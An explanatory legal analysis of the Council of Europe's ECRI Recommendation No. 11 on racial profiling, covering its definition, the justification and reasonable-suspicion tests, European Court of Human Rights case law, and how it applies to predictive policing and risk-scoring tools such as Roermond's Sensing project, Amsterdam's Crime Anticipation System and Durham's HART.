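# ECRI's Recommendation No. 11 on racial profiling and what it means for algorithmic policing

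## What does Recommendation No. 11 say, and how does it define racial profiling?

The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI) is the anti-racism monitoring body of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union but includes all its members. On 29 June 2007 ECRI adopted General Policy Recommendation No. 11, on racism and discrimination in police work. The recommendation defines racial profiling, asks governments to prohibit it by law, and sets out the conditions that should be met before police check, watch or investigate anyone.

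A summit of the Council's heads of state and government set up ECRI in 1993. Each member state appoints one member. *Preventing and combating racism and intolerance within law enforcement agencies* (2023), a factsheet by ECRI's secretariat, lists the criteria for appointment as independence, impartiality, moral authority and expertise. Much of ECRI's work consists of country reports, in which it examines the member states in cycles and tells each government what to change. Its general policy recommendations go to all the governments.

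Both sorts of recommendation are advice, so a government that ignores Recommendation No. 11 breaks no treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, is a treaty that binds all 46 states, and people who believe a state has violated it can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. But the Convention does not mention profiling, as Cilevičs noted in *Ethnic profiling in Europe* (2020), a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly.

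Governments have used that freedom. The draft resolution that Cilevičs presented called on states to implement Recommendation No. 11 in full, thirteen years after its adoption. ECRI cites its later country reports on Romania, Ireland, Moldova and Cyprus as advising states to define profiling and prohibit it by law, which was its first request in 2007.

### Why ECRI wrote it, and what is in it

ECRI published an explanatory memorandum with the recommendation to explain how to read its terms. In it, ECRI (2007) says it acted because its country monitoring had turned up information that police racism, including racial profiling, had intensified and taken on a new dimension, particularly through the fight against terrorism. ECRI acknowledges that the police face real difficulties, but says profiling cannot be a response to them because it violates human rights, reinforces prejudice among the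 public and makes people less safe, since it is ineffective.

The claim about effectiveness is empirical, and ECRI does little to support it. Later in the same memorandum, it complains that member states had done very little research on profiling, and it lists effectiveness among the things nobody had properly studied. The human rights argument does not depend on the empirical one, but a police chief who believed that profiling works would find little reason in the memorandum to change their mind.

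The recommendation has twenty numbered points in four parts. In Part I, ECRI defines racial profiling, calls for a ban on it, and asks for research and data collection, a reasonable suspicion standard and training. Part II covers all racial discrimination and racially motivated misconduct by police, and ECRI's requests there include an independent body to investigate complaints. Part III covers racist offences that the police should investigate, whoever commits them. Part IV covers police relations with minority groups, including recruitment and the use of interpreters.

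### The definition

Under ECRI's definition, police engage in racial profiling when they use "grounds such as" a person's language, religion, skin colour, race, nationality, or ethnic or national origin in "control, surveillance or investigation activities" and have "no objective and reasonable justification" for doing so. The memorandum defines nearly all of these terms more broadly than their wording suggests.

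ECRI defines "police" as anyone who exercises, or holds by law, the power to use force to maintain law and order, which normally includes preventing and detecting crime. The definition applies whatever a body's name or structure and whoever it answers to, so it covers intelligence services, border officials and private companies that exercise police powers.

The list of grounds is open, as the words "such as" indicate. ECRI adds country of origin, and gives the example of checks on passengers who arrive on flights from particular countries. A ground also counts when the police are wrong about it. If officers question a man because they wrongly take him for a Muslim, they have still profiled him on grounds of religion. ECRI also says that a person can be a victim of profiling because of the company they keep. It rejects theories of separate races, but keeps the word "race" so as not to exclude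 people whom others wrongly perceive as belonging to one.

The memorandum lists stops and searches, identity checks, vehicle inspections, searches of homes, raids, wire-tapping and data mining as examples of the activities covered, and this list is also open-ended. The definition does not cover how officers treat someone already in custody, because the purpose is no longer control, surveillance or investigation. Discriminatory treatment in custody may still be unlawful under the general ban on racial discrimination.

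ECRI's definition of racial profiling does not require hostility. ECRI thinks profiling comes mainly from the stereotype that some groups are more prone to crime than others. But it wants the ban to also cover cases where that stereotype is hard to trace, and criteria that look neutral but mostly affect one group.

### What would count as a justification

Most disputes concern the phrase "objective and reasonable justification", which ECRI took from the case law of the Strasbourg court. It requires that the police pursue a legitimate aim and that there be a reasonable relationship of proportionality between the means they use and that aim. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, so the police can usually meet the first requirement, and the outcome depends almost entirely on proportionality.

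ECRI says that use of these grounds "can hardly be justified" except where police are working from a specific suspect description, within the relevant time limits. If a witness says that a robber was a tall white man in a red jacket, officers may look for someone matching that description while it is fresh. A general belief that white men commit more robberies would not justify singling them out. Where there is no suspect description, ECRI wants police activity to be based strictly on individual behaviour, "accumulated intelligence", or both. It does not explain what accumulated intelligence is, and the phrase could cover a lot.

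ECRI relies on *Timishev v. Russia*, a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, for legal authority. The court held that no difference in treatment based "exclusively or to a decisive extent on a person's ethnic origin" could be objectively justified in a contemporary democratic society. This rule is nearly absolute, but it applies only when ethnic origin is at least decisive. ECRI's own definition has no such threshold, so any use of ethnic origin is enough to raise the question of racial profiling, and the police then need a justification.

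To judge whether a measure is proportionate, ECRI sets out a test with three criteria.

- **Effectiveness** is the ability of the measure to achieve its purpose. The assessor looks at how far it has led to the identification of criminals. Against that go its effect on the willingness of minority groups to work with the police and the risk that it diverts officers from real crime.
- **Necessity** turns on alternatives. If a less invasive measure would achieve the same aim, the police should use that one.
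- **Harm** starts with the individual's rights to private life, liberty and freedom from discrimination. ECRI then widens it to cover the way a measure can institutionalise prejudice and make discrimination respectable among the public. The manner of a stop matters as well, since courtesy and an explanation do a lot to shape how a person experiences it.

ECRI also counts as harm the stigma a group suffers when police concentrate on specific crimes or geographical areas. Commanders make these decisions well before any officer stops anyone.

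Under *Timishev*, a measure cannot be justified if ethnic origin was decisive. The test therefore matters when ethnicity was one factor among several, when the criterion was neutral on its face, or when the ground was nationality, for which the court demands "very weighty reasons" but does not exclude justification altogether. In these cases, ECRI does not say how much weight each criterion carries or set a threshold for passing. It only tells assessors to read "justification" as restrictively as possible, so two assessors could apply the criteria honestly to the same measure and disagree.

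### Reasonable suspicion

The other safeguard applies before a check takes place. ECRI asks states to pass laws that let police use powers of control, surveillance or investigation only on a suspicion "founded on objective criteria". The idea comes from the European Code of Police Ethics, which the Council of Europe's governments adopted in 2001. Under the Code, police need a reasonable suspicion of an actual or possible offence before they investigate. ECRI extended this requirement to control and surveillance, and so to ordinary identity checks on the street.

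Recommendation No. 11 offers some working rules for training officers. The grounds for a suspicion should be strong enough that a reasonable third person would share it. An officer who knows in advance that a check has little or no chance of detecting an offence cannot have reasonable suspicion. If officers reasonably suspect that someone has committed or may commit an offence in a clearly identified area, they may use these powers on everyone in that area, provided they do so without discrimination.

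Read literally, the standard would end random checks, because police could act only on suspicion and a random check involves none. Many European police forces have legal powers that are incompatible with this, and the European Court of Human Rights has heard some of the resulting cases.

### The Strasbourg court on profiling

According to the European Roma Rights Centre's *Lingurar v Romania (third party intervention, 2019)* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights did not use the term "ethnic profiling" until *Lingurar*, a judgment of April 2019. The case arose from a 2011 raid by 85 police and gendarmes on a Roma community in Vâlcele. According to the court's press release, *Police discriminated against Roma family by using ethnic profiling* (2019), the court unanimously found that the officers had ill-treated the family who complained, that the raid was racially motivated, and that the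 investigation afterwards was ineffective.

The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Lingurar v. Romania (Application No. 48474/14)* that the police's intervention plan, written before the raid, recorded the ethnic composition of the community and referred to alleged high criminality among Roma. Police forces do not often write this down, so proof was unusually easy to find.

Identity checks are harder, because it is usually the officer's word against that of the person stopped. The European Court of Human Rights decided two such cases on 18 October 2022. In *Case of Basu v. Germany* (2022), federal police checked a German man of Indian origin and his daughter on a train just past the Czech border. He said they were the only dark-skinned people in the carriage and the only ones checked. An officer told him the check was random and later mentioned cigarette smuggling, but confirmed that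 there was no specific suspicion against him. The German administrative courts dismissed his claim without examining it, saying he had no legitimate interest in a ruling once the check was over.

The European Court of Human Rights held that a person with an arguable claim of racial targeting is entitled to an independent investigation. The officer's own superior authority had conducted the inquiry, so it was not independent, and the German courts had not heard the witnesses. Germany had therefore violated the ban on discrimination in Article 14 of the Convention, read together with the right to private life in Article 8. The Court said it was unable to determine whether the check had been racial profiling.

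In this judgment, the court quotes the definition of racial profiling from ECRI's Recommendation No. 11 among the relevant international texts. In its own reasoning, it relies on the Recommendation to say that profiling stigmatises and alienates people and that states should investigate allegations of it effectively. The court does not apply the definition as a legal test or discuss the reasonable suspicion standard, although the case concerned a suspicionless check near a border, an obvious occasion to do so.

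Judge Pavli, dissenting in part, thought the court should also have required Germany to show an objective reason for the check. Otherwise, he argued, a state that declines to investigate is in a better position than one that does, because the missing facts count against the victim. The majority's reasoning does not seem to contain a good answer to this.

The other applicant, a Pakistani man, lost his case at the European Court of Human Rights, *Case of Muhammad v. Spain* (2022). He said a Barcelona officer had told him he was being stopped for being black, while the officers said he had mocked them as they drove by. The court accepted the Spanish courts' conclusion that his attitude had caused the stop, and it refused to treat the fact that no white person was stopped on the same street as an indication of racial motive. The international texts it quoted included ECRI's country report on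 Spain and the older Recommendation No. 7 on anti-discrimination law, but not No. 11. Two judges added in a separate opinion that the case law was also in line with No. 11. That seems to overstate the agreement, given how differently the court and ECRI treat checks made without suspicion.

In *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (February 2024), the European Court of Human Rights moved closer to Judge Pavli's position. According to Capellà i Ricart's *A Critical Perspective on ECtHR Jurisprudence on Racial Profiling in Policing*, officers at Zurich railway station stopped a Swiss citizen of African descent because he had looked away from one of them. This time the court found discrimination in the check itself as well as in the handling of the complaint. It reversed the burden of proof. Verfassungsblog's *The ECtHR Advances the Battle against Racial Profiling in Wa Baile* (2024) stresses that two things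 helped the court do this. Switzerland lacked an adequate framework for preventing profiling, and human rights bodies had reported on the problem. The court based its account of what states must do partly on a 2020 United Nations recommendation about profiling by law enforcement.

In *Seydi and Others v. France*, decided in June 2025, six men of North African or sub-Saharan origin complained to the European Court of Human Rights about identity checks. Only Karim Touil, who had been checked three times in ten days in the centre of Besançon, won his case. Reuters' *Europe's top rights court rules against France in racial profiling case* (2025) describes this as the first such verdict against France. One of the checks had no identifiable legal basis, an officer had insulted and slapped him, and official statistics pointed to a wider practice. Together, these facts shifted the burden of proof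 to the state, which offered no objective and reasonable justification.

The other five could not show that police had treated anyone else differently. Khanna (2025), in *Seydi and Others v. France*, objects that this was nearly impossible because French police kept no record of whom they checked. She also points out that the court appears to have misread an earlier judgment, *Di Trizio v. Switzerland*. The court cited it for the view that statistics alone cannot reveal discrimination, but the cited paragraph describes how the court had moved away from that view.

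ECRI's definition and the court's case law therefore share a central phrase but little procedure. ECRI recommends that police have an objective reason before they act, and that the state collect the figures that show a pattern. In court, the state has to explain itself only after an individual has brought enough evidence to raise a presumption. The definition has been more successful as a common vocabulary. The Parliamentary Assembly used almost the same words in a 2014 resolution, and *From perception to proof* (2024), by Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, still quotes the definition.

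In all these cases, officers decided for themselves whom to stop or which community to raid. Software can now take over part of that decision, and it comes in two main kinds. Place-based predictive policing marks areas on a map where crime is likely to be recorded, typically based on past crime records, and commanders use these forecasts to direct patrols. Person-based risk scoring gives an individual a number or category for how likely they are to offend or be involved in crime, and police may use it to decide whom to watch or visit.

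## Does the definition cover predictive policing and risk scores?

ECRI did not mention crime forecasts or risk scores in Recommendation No. 11. Its definition of racial profiling is worded generally, and whether it covers these tools depends mostly on what the police do with the software's output. The definition fits a score that officers use to choose which cars to pull over. It fits less well when a commander uses a forecast only to decide where to send patrols, and it does not cover most decisions about people already in custody.

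### Applying the definition to software

ECRI's list of activities in paragraph 36 of the explanatory memorandum includes "data mining/data trawling". This seems to imply, though ECRI does not say so, that police profiling can happen at a computer before an officer meets the person, or without any meeting at all.

In 2007 the phrase probably brought to mind something cruder than current software. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German authorities used data mining to look for "sleeper" terrorist cells, relying partly on protected characteristics. Williams and Kind (2019), in *Data-driven Policing*, a study for the European Network Against Racism, note that Germany's Constitutional Court ruled this unlawful in 2006 unless there was a concrete danger to security or lives. A person writes the profile for that kind of search, whereas a trained model derives it from past records. This difference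 should not matter, because nothing in ECRI's list depends on how the profile was made.

The definition also requires "use by the police". A police service that acts on the output of forecasting software is "police" in ECRI's sense, but the company that sells the software is not, because it has no power to use force. Profiling can come from an institution as well as from an individual officer's decision. In paragraph 39 ECRI discusses profiling that "results from institutional policies and practices", and a decision to adopt a scoring tool looks like such a policy.

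Because paragraph 37 does not require a traceable stereotype, a police force cannot defend a biased tool by showing that the programmers had no prejudices.

### Proxies

The most difficult word in the definition is "grounds". A developer can easily leave race, religion and nationality out of a model, but the model may still include proxies, which are seemingly neutral data, such as postcodes, that correlate with a protected characteristic. If the one-sentence definition stood alone, a police force could reasonably argue that it had used postcodes and not ethnicity.

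ECRI closes most of this gap in paragraph 38, where it says that profiling can be indirect. Its example is a profile under which police stop all women who wear a headscarf. The criterion is clothing rather than religion, but it would disproportionately affect Muslim women, so the profile could be racial profiling if the police had no objective and reasonable justification. Applying the same reasoning to postcodes takes only a small inference, because ECRI does not limit which neutral criteria count.

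A headscarf is an unusually good proxy, though. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a city's population but 30% of the people a postcode rule flags. ECRI does not say how large a gap makes the impact disproportionate, so a court or equality body would have to decide.

In a model with many inputs, each input may correlate only weakly with ethnicity while the total score correlates strongly. ECRI's definition of indirect discrimination, in paragraph 49, covers any apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group at a disadvantage. Scoring people with a model is a practice, so on this reading an assessor can look at the results of the whole model without finding the one variable responsible. ECRI does not say this about software, but requiring assessors to find that variable would let a police force make a tool easier to defend by making it more complicated.

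Someone's own police record can also be a proxy. Probation and prison services estimate the chance of reoffending with a formula called the Offender Group Reconviction Score. Its inputs include a person's age at their first official sanction and first conviction. Williams and Kind argue that if police stop minority teenagers more often than others, those teenagers will get higher scores because of the stops, not because they commit more crime. ECRI's definition does not cover this formula, because probation officers are not police. It would cover a tool with the same inputs if the police used it to decide whom to watch.

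All of this depends on the memorandum. If a country copied only the one-sentence definition into its law, whether proxies were covered would depend on its judges or its general discrimination law.

### Roermond: a score that used nationality

Roermond is a Dutch city of about 42,000 people near the German border, with an outlet shopping centre that attracts 8 million visitors a year. From January 2019 to October 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2021), Dutch police ran a project there called Sensing, meant to catch shoplifters and similar offenders as they arrived by car. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) gives the fullest account, based on police documents and an interview with two senior officers.

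Cameras and other sensors recorded every car driving in and around the city. Software gave each car points for matching certain criteria, and a car with a high enough score produced a "hit", which went to patrol officers. The officers decided whether to respond, and if they did, they usually looked at the people inside before deciding whether to stop the car.

The project targeted "mobile banditry", a police term for property crime by travelling foreign groups, mostly from Eastern Europe. The definition excluded crimes by Dutch nationals. Yet according to police figures reproduced by Amnesty International, 1,106 of the 1,854 people suspected of shoplifting or pickpocketing in Roermond between 2010 and 2014 were Dutch. Only 313 met the criteria for mobile banditry.

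In September 2018 the police said that a Romanian number plate would add points to a car's score. By November 2019 they thought the people they were looking for mostly drove cars with German plates. It is not quite clear what happened to the rule after that, because Amnesty International writes in one place that police were considering switching it off in August 2020, and in another that it was already inactive because it had proved too generic. Other likely criteria were several passengers, a route from Germany towards the shopping centre, and a small white German rental car three to five years old.

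The definition clearly covers the period when the plate rule was active, because nationality is one of the grounds ECRI names and a plate is a close proxy for it. In an earlier Dutch project called Moelander, which did not use a score, officers picked out cars with Central and Eastern European plates for checks. According to Amnesty International, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 2018 that this was an indirect distinction by nationality or ethnic origin, which only special circumstances could justify, and in 2020 an appeal court found no justification.

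Switching off the plate rule would not have solved the problem, because the police had already used nationality to choose their target. Amnesty International concludes that the definition of mobile banditry discriminated directly by nationality and indirectly by ethnic origin, since Roma are more likely to hold an Eastern European nationality than a Dutch, German or Belgian one. The finding of direct discrimination follows from the project's design. It is less clear whether the remaining criteria would discriminate on their own. Many German families would fit the description of a German car with several passengers heading to an outlet centre, and the police's records were too poor to show who was flagged.

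The police's best defence would be paragraph 29, where ECRI accepts policing based on individual behaviour "and/or accumulated intelligence". The "and/or" suggests that intelligence can be enough without any suspicious behaviour. The Roermond police had an internal study of mobile banditry, and a force could describe both the study and the score built on it as accumulated intelligence.

But a headscarf profile could also come from an intelligence report, and ECRI still says that it could be racial profiling. So a protected ground, or a proxy for one, does not become acceptable because it appeared in an intelligence report. This is an inference, but ECRI's instruction to interpret "justification" as restrictively as possible supports it. The defence is stronger for another of the likely Sensing criteria, whether police databases already linked the car to a crime. Such a link is intelligence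 in the ordinary sense, at least if it was sound.

The Roermond study was also weak. It relied on the impression of Bulgarian and Romanian officers that Roma commit most pickpocketing in their countries, and applied it to a Dutch city whose police do not record ethnicity. Police told Amnesty International that the project's design did not allow them to measure its effectiveness properly. When they did evaluate a stop, they treated the car leaving Roermond afterwards as a sign that they had prevented a crime. It is hard to see how Sensing could pass ECRI's proportionality test on this evidence.

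A points system raises a question that the Strasbourg court's *Timishev* rule was not written to address. That rule depends on whether ethnic origin was decisive. If a hit needs 10 points and a car has 8 without its plate and 11 with it, the plate was decisive for that car, but it would make no difference to a car that has 12 points without it. The same scoring rule could therefore be decisive for some drivers and irrelevant for others, and nobody can tell which without the weights, which the Dutch police kept secret.

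### Amsterdam: a map of risky areas

Amsterdam's police have used a place-based tool, the Crime Anticipation System, since 2014. According to Williams and Kind in 2019, the system forecasts where burglaries, muggings and assaults will happen within a two-week period. It combines past crime records with official statistics on the age, income and benefit payments of people in each area, and grades areas red, orange or yellow. Police then increase surveillance in the red areas.

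These inputs are neutral on their face, so the question is again whether using them amounts to indirect profiling. A system that counted residents by origin would be different. A Vice (2020) headline about Dutch predictive policing included "Number of non-Western immigrants" in a list of area statistics, but did not name the system that used them. A forecast with that input would use national origin explicitly, even though it scored places rather than people.

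It is less certain that sending out more patrols is a "control, surveillance or investigation" activity. The examples in paragraph 36 nearly all involve doing something to particular people, their homes or their data, and driving a police car down a street more often does none of this. ECRI clearly had deployment in mind when it wrote paragraph 34, on the stigma of concentrating police in certain areas. But that stigma belongs to the harm criterion, which an assessor considers only after deciding that the measure involves a covered activity. Paragraph 34 is therefore stronger evidence that deployment concerned ECRI than that the definition covers it.

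Extra patrols probably count when their purpose is to watch the people in an area, which is how Williams and Kind describe the Amsterdam system. Any stops the patrols make probably count whatever the patrols' purpose. A government that disagreed about the patrols would still have to deal with the ban on racial discrimination in Part II of the recommendation, which applies to police activities generally.

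A force might justify the stops under paragraph 46, which allows checks on everyone in a clearly identified area where officers reasonably suspect an offence. On a quick reading, a forecast meets both conditions, because it marks a specific square on a map and gives officers a reason to think that an offence may happen there.

Under the same paragraph, an officer has no reasonable suspicion if they know that a check will probably find nothing. Forecasts of this kind pick out areas where crime is more likely than elsewhere, but it may still be unlikely there. Suppose, for illustration, that a red area has a 10% chance of a burglary in the next two weeks and that 5,000 people pass through it in that time. Even assuming that any burglar would be among them, an officer who stops one passer-by at random has a 1 in 50,000 chance of stopping the burglar. An officer who understood the forecast would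 therefore know that the check would almost certainly find nothing.

The argument would be weaker for a forecast that covered one street for one hour, or that drew on a specific tip. ECRI's condition that area checks take place "without discrimination" rules out singling out minority residents for checks within a flagged area. Paragraph 46 does not make clear whether the condition also rules out a map that flags mostly minority neighbourhoods. That depends on how the concept of indirect discrimination applies.

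There is some reason to expect such maps. Williams and Kind cite a 2007 study by Haining and Law in which police officers tended to see ethnically mixed areas as the ones with serious violence, even when their own force's crime records contradicted this. If officers patrol according to that belief, their patrols will affect the records that a system later learns from.

### Durham: a risk score in custody

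Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with researchers at the University of Cambridge and has since stopped using it. The model classed people under arrest as being at high, moderate or low risk of reoffending over the next two years. Officers could offer those in the moderate group a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let people avoid prosecution if they completed it. Most of the model's inputs concerned a person's offending history. Ethnicity was not an input, but early versions used the person's home postcode.

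The postcode is the sort of proxy that paragraph 38 covers, but HART probably falls outside the profiling definition because ECRI excludes the treatment of people in custody. Officers consulted HART after an arrest, when deciding what to do with the person next.

A force would not gain much from this. The general ban on racial discrimination would still apply, and in paragraph 49 ECRI defines indirect discrimination using the same justification test as for profiling. If the postcode made minority suspects less likely to get a place on Checkpoint, Durham would have needed a legitimate aim and proportionate means, just as it would for a street stop. The requests that ECRI ties specifically to profiling would no longer apply, above all the reasonable suspicion standard, but that standard makes little sense for someone already under arrest.

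ECRI's exclusion depends on the purpose of an activity, so the same score could fall under the definition in one use but not in another. If police had kept a suspect's HART category and used it a year later to decide whose home to visit, the definition would probably have applied, because that use is surveillance. Police databases make scores easy to reuse. The Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members that London's Metropolitan Police ran when Williams and Kind wrote, gave each person a red, amber or green rating for violence. Housing associations and job centres could also see the ratings.

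These risk scores often take account of whom a person knows. ECRI includes discrimination by association in paragraph 38, but it means contact with people identified by ethnicity, religion or another protected ground. A score that rises because someone's friends have convictions is therefore not automatically discrimination by association. To be covered, it would have to qualify as indirect discrimination, which requires evidence that it disadvantages one group.

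### The UN committee's broader definition

So far, applying Recommendation No. 11 to software has been largely a matter of inference. In the best-known commentary, Williams and Kind do not mention ECRI or its recommendation. They make a criminological argument that minorities will bear most of the effects of new police technology because police already stop them more, that tools such as facial recognition misidentify them more often, and that predictive systems will turn past discrimination into forecasts. If they are right, their argument is relevant to the disproportionate impact that paragraph 38 requires, but they did not set out to apply a legal definition.

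The UN's Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) came closer. Its eighteen independent experts monitor a treaty with 182 member states. In November 2020 it adopted General Recommendation No. 36, on racial profiling by law enforcement. The recommendation, like ECRI's, is not binding. Moeckli (2022), in *General Recommendation No. 36 (2020) on Preventing and Combating Racial Profiling*, calls it the first document by an international human rights body to deal thoroughly with algorithmic profiling. He also cites ECRI's Recommendation No. 11, as earlier guidance on profiling in general, so he evidently did not think it had covered algorithmic profiling thoroughly.

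Unlike ECRI, CERD explicitly addresses predictive policing and risk scores. It warns about the use of algorithms to predict crime by locality, group or individual, and identifies postcodes in segregated cities as proxies for race or ethnic origin. It also discusses the scores that courts use for bail and sentencing, which are closer to HART than to a street stop. CERD does not rely on Recommendation No. 11 for any of this. It quotes ECRI's definition in a survey of existing definitions and cites the recommendation once more, in support of an independent complaints body. Its recommendations on artificial intelligence do not refer to ECRI.

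CERD did not adopt ECRI's definition either. It took one from a 2001 UN conference in Durban, under which profiling means police "relying, to any degree, on race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin" when they investigate people or decide whether someone is involved in crime. The main difference is that only ECRI's definition depends on whether the police had an objective and reasonable justification. CERD left this out, although a few paragraphs earlier it had listed the absence of a justification as a common element of existing definitions.

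Moeckli criticises the omission. If police look for someone who matches witnesses' description of a robber's skin colour, they rely on colour to some degree, so they are profiling under CERD's definition but not under ECRI's. He is surely right about the robber, but forecasting software produces what he calls predictive profiles, which are meant to pick out people who may be involved in crimes that have not yet happened or been discovered, rather than people who match a witness's description. He says these profiles are the main problem. For a system like Sensing with its plate rule switched on, both definitions would very likely lead to the same conclusion, CERD's more quickly.

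The lack of a justification test in CERD's definition matters more for proxies. Crime records, income and ethnicity are correlated in many cities, so almost any crime map will affect some groups more than others. If every such effect counted as profiling and no justification were possible, police could hardly use crime maps, including those that mostly protect the people who live in the areas marked as high-crime. CERD's definition does not necessarily go that far, because it covers reliance on race, and CERD treats proxies separately as a risk in the data. ECRI can include proxies in its concept of profiling because it lets the police justify what they do.

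ECRI's definition also includes religion, language and nationality, whereas CERD does not list language or nationality and treats religion as something that may intersect with racial discrimination. A model that flagged people for visiting a mosque would fall under ECRI's definition without anyone having to argue that religion was a proxy for ethnic origin.

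## What has ECRI itself said about algorithms in policing, and what has newer law added?

ECRI has said very little about algorithms in policing. It listed data mining among police activities in 2007, and in 2025 it wrote one paragraph on facial recognition in an annual report. It does not seem to have taken a position on crime forecasts or risk scores. The longer Council of Europe texts on the subject mostly record other people's views. Binding law has gone further. The European Union has banned one type of person-based prediction since February 2025, and the Council of Europe has opened a treaty on artificial intelligence for signature. The ban and the treaty each cover only part of what Recommendation No. 11 covers.

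### The 2018 study

The most detailed account is *Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence, and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2018), by Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. He wrote the study for the Council of Europe's Anti-discrimination Department, not for ECRI. It is easy to mistake for ECRI's own work because he also examined what monitoring bodies such as ECRI should do about discriminatory AI. According to a notice at the front, he is responsible for the opinions, which do not necessarily reflect the Council's official policy.

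He gives predictive policing only a short paragraph, but explains its main danger earlier, in a passage on training data. If police pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime, they will register more crime there than elsewhere. The figures then make it look like a high-crime area, so commanders send more officers, who register still more crime. He takes this feedback loop from the researchers Lum and Isaac. The example is hypothetical, and he offers no measurements from a European police force.

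His main example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a program used in parts of the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The program does not use race as an input. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS denied that the program was unfair. Part of the disagreement was about calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in every group. Statisticians have shown that if groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot also have the same error rates for each group.

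A made-up case shows why. A tool sorts 100 people from each of two groups into high and low risk. In both groups, 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people reoffend, so each label means the same in both groups. The tool labels 75 people in the first group high risk, but only 25 in the second. In the first group, 50 people do not reoffend, and 30 of them (60%) were labelled high risk. In the second group, 70 people do not reoffend, and 10 of them (about 14%) were labelled high risk.

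COMPAS is a tool for courts, so ECRI's profiling definition does not cover it, but a police risk score could have the same problem. ECRI asks whether a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. It does not say whether unequal error rates count as a disadvantage when the score is calibrated. They probably should be enough to make the police justify the tool, since the people wrongly labelled would face the extra checks.

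Zuiderveen Borgesius also identified a gap in discrimination law. A model can sort people into new categories that do not correlate with ethnicity or any other protected ground. Stopping people on that basis might be arbitrary, but it would not be racial profiling in ECRI's sense. The stops would still have to meet ECRI's reasonable suspicion standard, which applies whatever the grounds for the stop.

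He suggested that monitoring bodies get help from computer scientists, who can often find problems just by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs. The bodies could also commission research, set up a working party, help develop a human rights impact assessment for AI, and press for regulation. He wanted separate rules for each sector, since a false positive matters more when it leads to an arrest than when it raises a price. For public bodies he proposed a sunset clause, under which they would evaluate a system after, say, three years and consider abolishing it if the results were poor.

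He cites three of ECRI's general recommendations but not No. 11, which would have been an obvious starting point for rules on policing.

### What ECRI has said since

In the summer of 2020, after the death of George Floyd, ECRI (2020) adopted a statement on racist police abuse. ECRI repeated that states must expressly prohibit racial profiling by law, and called for more diverse recruitment, human rights training, dialogue with minority groups, protection for whistle-blowers, support for victims and independent investigations. The statement did not mention algorithms, although the Roermond police were scoring cars at the time and CERD addressed predictive policing later that year. The omission is understandable in a short response to police violence.

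The 2023 factsheet by ECRI's secretariat comes slightly closer to addressing algorithms, stating in its introduction that new technology may raise new issues that require new responses. It proposes no such response in the 20 points that follow, where the only equipment it mentions is body-worn cameras.

ECRI went further in its annual report for 2024 (ECRI, 2025), which made racial profiling the first of its four main themes. In paragraph 11, ECRI noted concerns about police plans to make extensive use of facial recognition, software that compares faces with stored images. Research in some member states indicated that the technology could misidentify people or wrongly mark them as suspects, and that this risk was significantly higher for groups already exposed to discrimination. In a single sentence of advice, ECRI called for "adequate safeguards" when police introduce new technologies or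 develop existing ones. *Racial profiling still rife across the EU, Council of Europe says* (Walker, 2025), a Euronews article on the report, featured the warning about facial recognition prominently.

The advice is broad enough to include crime forecasts and risk scores, but ECRI does not say what the safeguards should be or who should check them. Its reasoning is also specific to facial recognition, because it concerns misidentification, which a more accurate system would reduce. A risk score can discriminate even when everyone is correctly identified, because the fault lies in the police records or the criteria. ECRI cited Recommendation No. 11 one paragraph earlier, in its general remarks on profiling, but did not apply it to the technology.

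Paragraph 6 of the same report may be more relevant to crime maps. In it, ECRI reported claims that intensifying checks in specific neighbourhoods, without concrete suspicion against an individual, led to profiling. Police can use forecasts to choose such neighbourhoods, though ECRI does not mention forecasts.

ECRI's country reports since 2019 do not appear to address predictive policing, risk scoring or facial recognition, although a passing remark would be easy to miss. The secretariat compiled the 2023 factsheet mainly from country reports and included no recommendation on any of the three, which is indirect evidence for the earlier years.

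In June 2024 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) sent ECRI information on several issues, including bias in police facial recognition. ECRI published its report on Ireland in October 2025. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *CoE body calls for hate-speech measures*, the report's 15 recommendations include a law that "clearly prohibits" racial profiling by police, which ECRI had asked all governments for in 2007.

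The UN committee has been more direct with individual governments. CERD (2024) asked the United Kingdom to ensure that the use of AI systems and facial recognition complies with human rights standards, and referred to its own general recommendation on profiling.

ECRI's current priorities do not suggest that it will do the same soon. In its annual report for 2025, ECRI (2026) says it decided that year to update Recommendation No. 10, on school education, partly because the text was 20 years old. Recommendation No. 11 is only about six months younger. The seventh cycle of country reports, which began in 2025, concentrates on hate speech and hate crime, and on equal treatment in education and health. Profiling is not a standing theme, though ECRI can still raise it as an issue specific to one country. In its account of trends in 2025, ECRI describes AI as a promising tool for detecting and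 moderating online hate speech, provided there is human oversight, transparency and suitable safeguards.

### The 2025 seminar

In October 2025, ECRI held a seminar in Strasbourg with equality bodies, the national institutions that combat discrimination. One panel was devoted to algorithmic bias and racial profiling, with speakers from Finnish and Dutch equality or human rights institutions, Equinet and the European Network Against Racism.

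The Council of Europe's event report, *Annual seminar with equality bodies*, summarises their views. They thought AI could widen the reach of profiling and make it harder to detect or prove. They warned that a system trained on past policing may treat discriminatory practices as "effective". If police checked one group more often and therefore recorded more of its offences, a model could learn to recommend more checks on that group. This would also weaken ECRI's proportionality test, because the evidence of effectiveness would come from the practice being tested.

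Finnish law requires equality impact assessments, but according to the panel, authorities often fail to complete them before introducing automated systems, perhaps because the tools look impartial. The panel recommended such assessments before any use of AI that affects individuals, especially in policing. It also recommended that authorities halt or prohibit deployment if an assessment identifies a risk of discriminatory impact.

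Taken literally, the proposal is stricter than Recommendation No. 11, which lets police try to justify a disproportionate effect. Almost no police system is free of such risk, so a government that adopted the proposal would have to decide how much risk to allow.

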